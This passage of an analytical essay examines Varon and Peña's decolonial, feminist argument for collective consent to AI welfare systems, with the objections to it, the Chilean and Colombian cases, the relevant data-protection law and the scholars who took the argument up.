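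Arora, an Indian digital anthropologist, puts more weight on evidence about users. She has pointed out that researchers rarely ask marginalised people in the Global South what privacy means to them. Varon and Peña cite her on this gap but do not fill it. Their article draws on theory, official documents and other people's research, and includes no interviews with the families whose consent it discusses.

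Adams goes further than Varon did in 2021. Adams wants people to be able to imagine a future without AI, and she puts race at the centre of her argument. By 2024, in "Compost Engineers", Varon had moved closer to Adams's position.

The "Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper" (2020) takes almost the opposite practical view. It argues that because others have so often used new technology against Indigenous people, they should engage with AI "as early and vigorously as possible" and shape it. It also rejects the usual call for "human-centred" AI, since many Indigenous traditions do not place humans above other living beings. Varon and Peña quote both arguments with approval, though the call to engage is in tension with their readiness to refuse AI. None of the communities they list from the project is in Latin America, so the paper is a weak guide to what Indigenous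 people there want from AI.

### Objections to decolonial approaches

The best-known objections to decolonial thought were not about Varon. How much they damage her case depends on what she and Peña actually wrote.

In "Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor" (2012), Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argued that decolonisation means returning Indigenous land and life, and that using the word for other kinds of social reform lets settlers feel absolved without giving anything up. Mohamed and colleagues distinguish territorial decolonisation from structural decolonisation, which undoes colonial habits of power, language and thought, and say they are concerned with the structural kind. The distinction makes their meaning clear, but Tuck and Yang reject this use of the word.

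Varon and Peña similarly use a right over land as a model for a right over information, which doesn't return any land. They cite the United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights, which forbids states to remove Indigenous peoples from their land without their consent, and ask why the same principle should not cover data. They partly recognize the problem in a footnote, where they observe that states negotiated the declaration and ask why Indigenous nations should merely give consent when they could set the terms. They don't pursue the point, but "anti-colonial", the word they usually used in 2021, is at least a more modest term than "decolonial".

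The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò makes a different complaint in *Against Decolonisation* (2022). He thinks decolonial writers blame colonialism for too much and underrate what people in former colonies have chosen for themselves. Mohamed and colleagues have a partial answer, since they stress that colonised people resisted and changed opinion in the colonising countries.

Varon and Peña do less well here. In their 2021 article, they describe the Salta platform as an experiment that Microsoft conducted in partnership with the municipality, but a provincial ministry ran it and an Argentine governor promoted it. They also claim that technology companies caused or worsened most of the problems their products address, which is hard to believe of teenage pregnancy in Salta. They do quote Chilean children's groups that opposed the child-risk system, so local people appear in the article as critics.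 But local officials were more involved in these systems than the article's account of Microsoft suggests.

The third objection concerns data colonialism, a thesis Varon and Peña take from Couldry and Mejias. Couldry and Mejias argue that colonialism appropriated resources, set up unequal relations to secure them, shared the gains unequally and spread ideas that justified all of this, and that companies now do the same with data from people's lives. Varon and Peña apply this thesis to consent forms, which they compare to colonial declarations that claimed territory without seeking real agreement.

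Critics reply that historical colonialism involved brutal physical violence and data collection does not. Mollema calls it "laughable" to place these technologies outside colonial violence when police and armies use them to identify, classify and imprison people. That is a fair answer about policing but less convincing about a welfare survey. Varon and Peña largely accept the difference, contrasting the violence of the old colonisers with the "subtle tools" of data colonialism.

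A harder problem with comparing data to land is that a family that answers a ministry's survey still has the information it gave, whereas a family whose land is taken no longer has it. The harm comes from what others can then do with the answers, so the analogy needs evidence of how they are used. Varon and Peña write that every public-sector project involving the big technology companies feeds those companies' databases and machine-learning systems. That may be true of some projects, but in the one they had studied most closely, for their notmy.ai research published earlier the same year, they had been unable to establish whether Microsoft had access to Brazil's welfare records.

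The last objection is that decolonial theory divides the world too neatly into North and South. Mohamed and colleagues raise it themselves, warning against "overly-simplified binaries" and against speaking for the oppressed. Their own examples weaken the objection, since they include Māori families in New Zealand and Black residents of New Orleans. Mollema identifies "Souths" inside rich countries and a "North" among the elites of poor ones.

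Varon and Peña had already made a similar argument. They describe two layers of extraction. Within a country, "dominant elites" classify the poor and make decisions about them, while rich states and their companies profit from supplying the tools to other countries. Their Colombian example fits this description well, since the state's tender would give a Colombian company a large welfare database to experiment with and training from experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Understanding that arrangement requires looking at both the North and the South.

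Local critics are also part of these relations. In *Challenges and Paradoxes in Decolonising HCI* (2022), Lazem, Giglitto and colleagues discuss the dilemmas that non-Western researchers in human-computer interaction face when they try to decolonise their own field. Varon, for example, criticises the power of Northern institutions from a Brazilian organisation, with Canadian research money and a Harvard fellowship. This does not make her wrong about Salta, but she does not fit a simple division between North and South.

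## Collective consent: who took up the argument and what is said against it

Varon and Peña wrote about consent before they wrote about AI. Their study of March 2019 compared consent to the use of data with sexual consent, and their article of December 2021 applied the comparison to welfare systems. They don't set out the argument in steps, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Consent makes permissible something that would otherwise be wrong, such as using a person's data. It can do so only if the person was able to refuse.
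2. People who depend on a social benefit cannot refuse when the benefit requires their data.
3. Their agreement is therefore not valid consent.
4. Data-protection law treats consent as the free choice of separate individuals, which hides the power that one side has over the other.
5. Consent should therefore be collective, continuing and open to withdrawal, and people should decide together whether a system ought to exist before anyone builds it.

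Varon and Peña rely on the feminist theorist Sara Ahmed for the link between consent and refusal. Ahmed describes subordination as being "deprived of no". Their point about individuals comes largely from the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who argues that people's privacy depends on their social and material surroundings, so the law should examine those conditions instead of focusing on the person who consents. In a welfare office, that would mean asking who wrote the form, what a family loses by not signing it and whether anyone else offers the same help.

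The last step of the argument is the weakest. If a family's consent is worthless because the family needs the benefit, the simplest remedy is to stop making the benefit depend on the data. Collective consent helps only if a group can refuse when its members individually cannot. Sometimes it can, since a ministry loses little when one family turns down its survey but may have to abandon a pilot if a whole neighbourhood does. Varon and Peña claim only that acting collectively might "partially redress power imbalances", which seems about right.

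### From sexual consent to data

The 2019 study ends with a matrix in which Peña and Varon list the qualities that feminists ask of sexual consent alongside those that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data law, requires of consent to data use.

| Sexual consent in feminist debates | Consent to data use |
|---|---|
| Active | Unambiguous, through an affirmative act |
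| Clear | Intelligible, in plain language |
| Informed | Informed |
| Specific | Specific, and distinct from other matters |
| Freely given | Freely given |
| Retractable | Easy to withdraw, though earlier processing stays lawful |
| Ongoing | No equivalent |
| Mutual | No equivalent |
| Based on equal power | No equivalent |
| Attentive to history and social structures | No equivalent |
| Adapted to the situation | Universal norms |

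Even where the columns agree, Peña and Varon argue that each quality of consent involves a separate action in feminist debates, whereas online a single click has to express them all.

Some of these qualities of consent don't apply well to a ministry's dealings with families. Peña and Varon trace "consent" to Latin words for feeling together, but people don't expect a ministry to share a family's feelings. Continuing consent is more useful, because a family's circumstances and the uses of a database both change. However, it could also mean more forms, and people already agree to forms they can't understand. The study cites a test that found 99 per cent of about 500 website contracts unreadable.

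Peña and Varon divide earlier critics into reformers, who want shorter notices and an active opt-in, and "consent agnostics", who think that notices and buttons cannot work at all. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, one of the agnostics, has urged people to stop trying to perfect consent and to set fair limits on where data may go. Peña and Varon agree with the agnostics that today's buttons do not work, but they still hope for a better kind of consent, though they offer no design for one. Their launch text, in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Ability to Say NO On the Internet* (2019), presents the study as a "critical provocation".

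### Chile's two letters

The best example in *Artificial intelligence and consent* is Chile's child-risk system, Alerta Niñez, which Varon and Peña called Alerta Infancia in 2019. It draws on government databases and on surveys by officials.

Official guidelines for a pilot included sample letters of acceptance and refusal for families. A family had to sign the letter of acceptance to receive the programme's benefits, and Varon and Peña found no clear information about how the state would use the data. The letter of refusal had the family declare that it had decided "in full knowledge of the potential benefits of this service". If the child later came to harm, a caseworker could use this signed statement against the parents as evidence that they had known what they were turning down.

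A signature meets the matrix's standard for active consent. But a family that doesn't know what the data are for can hardly give informed or specific consent, and the threat of losing benefits makes it doubtful that the consent is free.

Families could still say no through a letter of refusal, but by Varon and Peña's account, doing so meant giving up the help that the programme offered. The programme needs some data to provide that help, since a caseworker cannot visit a family without its address. It is much harder to justify making the family accept a risk score, or the reuse of its data elsewhere, in return for the visit.

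The argument fits better with Sisbén, the survey-based system Colombia uses to decide who may deserve social benefits. People must let the state share their answers with other databases or risk losing their benefits. Varon and Peña cite a 2020 study by López, who concludes that the policy spreads fear.

A milder version of the same all-or-nothing choice exists outside welfare. In interviews for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), people who contributed data to online communities described having to leave the community to keep their work out of AI training, a smaller loss than losing a benefit.

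### When the state does not need consent

A government lawyer could accept that such consent is invalid and still defend the system. Under the GDPR, consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data, and another is a task in the public interest. Chile's 1999 data-protection law, which was in force during the pilot, let public bodies process personal data without consent in matters within their powers. The Chilean authorities may therefore not have needed the signed letters. That would support Varon and Peña's suspicion that consent serves to make these systems look legitimate, but discrediting the letters might not stop the system.

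Much of their argument about refusal is already in European law. According to the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, consent is not free if a person cannot refuse without suffering for it, and is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly when a public authority asks for it. The 2019 matrix leaves this out, so it understates how far the regulation takes power into account.

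Brazil's data law similarly has a separate legal basis for processing data to carry out public policies. In 2022 the country's data-protection authority advised public bodies that consent is not usually the right basis for their work, because citizens can seldom decide freely when they face the state's powers.

Varon and Peña's doubt about whether consent can be free thus also appears in European and Brazilian law, but it leads to a different result there. Where consent cannot be free, the state should rely on another legal ground, and the family may then never receive a consent letter that it could refuse.

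Varon and Peña reply by asking whose interest a system serves if it automates historical inequalities. Theilen, Baur and colleagues similarly argue in *Feminist data protection* that any reading of the "public interest" involves preconceptions about which groups the state should regulate and watch.

This is a good reply, but it moves the argument away from consent. A system that entrenches inequality harms the public interest even if poor families have agreed to it. Collective consent then has the narrower purpose of giving the people a system targets a part in deciding what the public interest requires. An elected government would say it already represents them. Varon and Peña would presumably answer that the poorest citizens have had little say in systems like these. The Chilean letters do read as if nobody had consulted the families who were to sign them.

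### Who speaks for the group

Varon and Peña use international law to show that collective consent is not utopian. They cite the 1960 United Nations declaration on the independence of colonies, which rests on the right of peoples to determine their own future. Their main model is the 2007 declaration on Indigenous rights. Its Article 10, on relocation, requires "free, prior and informed consent", agreed compensation and, where possible, the option of return.

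They call this kind of consent "ongoing and retractable", but Article 10 provides an option to return later, not a right to withdraw consent while a relocation is under way.

Article 19 would have suited them better. It calls for states to consult Indigenous peoples, through their own representative institutions, to obtain their consent to laws and administrative measures that may affect them. An automated welfare system could easily be such a measure. Lawyers dispute whether the article amounts to a veto. Applying it to the families on a welfare register is also difficult, because they usually have no representative institutions. They are grouped together by an official category and may have little else in common.

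Varon and Peña's reservation about the declaration is that it leaves Indigenous nations to consent to terms they could help to set. This applies equally to collective consent to AI, because whoever asks for consent has usually written the proposal already.

*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) answers the question of who decides more concretely by proposing "consent assemblies". These are modelled on deliberative mini-publics, in which a small group of citizens, often picked by lot, discusses an issue before reaching a decision. An assembly could rule on the reuse of data to train generative AI, for example, or on smart homes, where it is hard to ask everyone for consent at the right moment. The proposal is conceptual and leaves trials to later research. A lottery would prevent the best-organised group from appointing itself, but a lottery of the whole population would not give the poorest families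 a majority on decisions that mainly affect them.

In Chile, children's rights groups spoke up for the families in an open letter of January 2019. They objected that Alerta Niñez imposed one set of social and cultural norms and encouraged stigma, especially against Indigenous people, migrants and people on low incomes. Ahmed gives some support for this kind of advocacy when she writes that less precarious people may have a political obligation to say no "on behalf of or alongside" those for whom refusing is too risky. But speaking alongside people is much easier to defend than speaking on their behalf, and Varon and Peña do not say whether any families had asked these groups to represent them. Some families may have wanted the help on offer.

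Collective consent raises a problem about dissenters, whichever way the group decides. In *Informed consent*, a report for India's Internet Democracy Project, Kovacs and Jain hold that nobody can consent for someone else. If so, a majority cannot consent for a mother who objects. If the majority rejects the system, her neighbour could lose a service she wants. Varon and Peña do not say what should happen to either woman. One possible rule would let the community veto a system but not enrol anyone who refused, which would protect the mother but not her neighbour.

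The same difficulty arises inside a household. In Chile's letter of refusal, the parents speak "as a family", although they may disagree with each other or with the teenager whom the system scores.

Personal refusal has limits too. Kovacs and Jain describe how a social network can use what a woman's friends disclose to infer her sexual orientation, even if she never joined. Similarly, a risk model trained on a thousand families could score another family that never answered the survey, if the state held other records on that family. This may be the best reason for deciding collectively, because it would apply even if every family were free to refuse.

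Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) point out in *Can AI be Consentful?* that once personal data have helped to train a model, removing their influence is difficult and may require retraining. A community that withdrew its consent would face the same obstacle, although it could still demand that the ministry switch the system off. This difficulty strengthens Varon and Peña's case for deciding before anyone builds a system.

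### Feminist doubts about consent

Feminist theory is a risky foundation for an argument about better consent, because many feminists distrust the concept. Kovacs and Jain review several of them. Catharine MacKinnon argues that patriarchal norms shape women's choices about sex so thoroughly that consent cannot serve its legal purpose. Carole Pateman doubts that anyone can tell consent from habitual acquiescence under such conditions. Robin West worries more narrowly that once consent is legally established, the law fails to account for the harm in sex that a woman agreed to but did not want.

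West's point applies to collective consent. A neighbourhood could debate a risk-scoring system properly, approve it and still suffer from it, and the approval would make the harm harder to challenge. Kovacs and Jain nevertheless want to strengthen consent, provided that the law also restricts harmful business models. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) offers a similar compromise, asking AI developers to obtain clear, affirmative consent but adding exercises meant to show them how difficult that is when one side has more power.

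In 2019, Peña and Varon had reported a related doubt from the French philosopher Geneviève Fraisse, who held that an "ethics of consent" cannot be political because it contains no shared picture of the society it is supposed to bring about. They added that, without such a picture, powerful interests could capture it. Their 2021 article still cites Fraisse in favour of a collective approach but omits her doubt.

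Another of their sources, Melissa Gira Grant, who writes about sex work, points in the opposite direction. She argues that sex workers consent to many things they do not want, and have legitimate reasons for doing so. A mother who signs the Chilean letter because she needs the benefit may be doing the same. Treating her consent as void prevents the ministry from using it as a defence, but also dismisses her own judgement. Varon and Peña use Gira Grant to show that consent is more than a yes or a no, but do not discuss this consequence. Their best answer would probably be that the mother's decision was reasonable and the ministry's offer was still unfair.

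### Who took up the argument

Writers on feminist data protection have taken up the argument most clearly. The 2021 article appeared in a special issue of Internet Policy Review on that subject, which Theilen and colleagues edited. Their introduction summarises the article, as is usual for a special issue. Their use of the 2019 study is better evidence of influence, because they had no need to mention it. They write that feminist writers on data seldom engage with data protection, name the study as one of two exceptions, and cite it again on the imbalance of power behind consent.

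In the same special issue, Jenni Hakkarainen agrees that algorithmic discrimination is a collective problem, but she instead recommends oversight bodies that can act for a group before any violation occurs. This would not require a community to reach agreement, but it would leave the decision with officials.

Kovacs and Jain, who finished their report no earlier than October 2020, cite the 2019 study twice. In the text, they cite it to support the point that unequal power can compel people to consent. In a note, they acknowledge "many overlaps" between the two lists of feminist principles but call the premises of the studies "very different". They start from the premise that data are an extension of the body, so a company that trades in data is treating part of a person as property. They therefore cover the same subject again and don't present their argument as a development of the earlier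 study.

In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) revise the seven principles of their book *Data Feminism* and suggest two more, one of them on consent. They note the objections that consent is too individual, simple and binary, but think a principle may still be useful if it covers "queer, collective and/or interdependent consent". This is close to Varon and Peña's position. The paper lists Coding Rights' website among examples of civil society work on feminist and decolonial AI, but cites none of Varon and Peña's papers.

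The sources suggest that the two pairs of writers reached similar views in different ways. Both pairs draw on the work of Patricia Hill Collins, Virginia Eubanks, Paola Ricaurte, and Couldry and Mejias on power and data. The only source on consent they share is *Building Consentful Tech*, a 2017 guide by Una Lee and Dann Toliver. Varon and Peña rely on Fraisse, on Yolinliztli Pérez and Lucía Melgar, and on American scholars of privacy. Klein and D'Ignazio rely on MacKinnon, on the philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff, and on research into how people interact with computers. They also use a model from Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health care provider, that defines consent as freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Four of those five qualities appear in both columns of the 2019 matrix, but they were common in feminist writing before either paper.

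The omission is a little surprising, since Klein and D'Ignazio say they deliberately sought out marginalised scholars and work by activists. However, their discussion of consent is only two paragraphs long, and one that short can leave out relevant work for no particular reason.

Pistilli and Trevelin do not cite Varon and Peña either. They begin from medical ethics and European data law, and most of their examples concern generative AI, such as the cloning of actors' voices. *From Clicks to Consensus* comes closest to a working design for collective consent, but it is unclear whether it draws on the 2019 study or the 2021 article.
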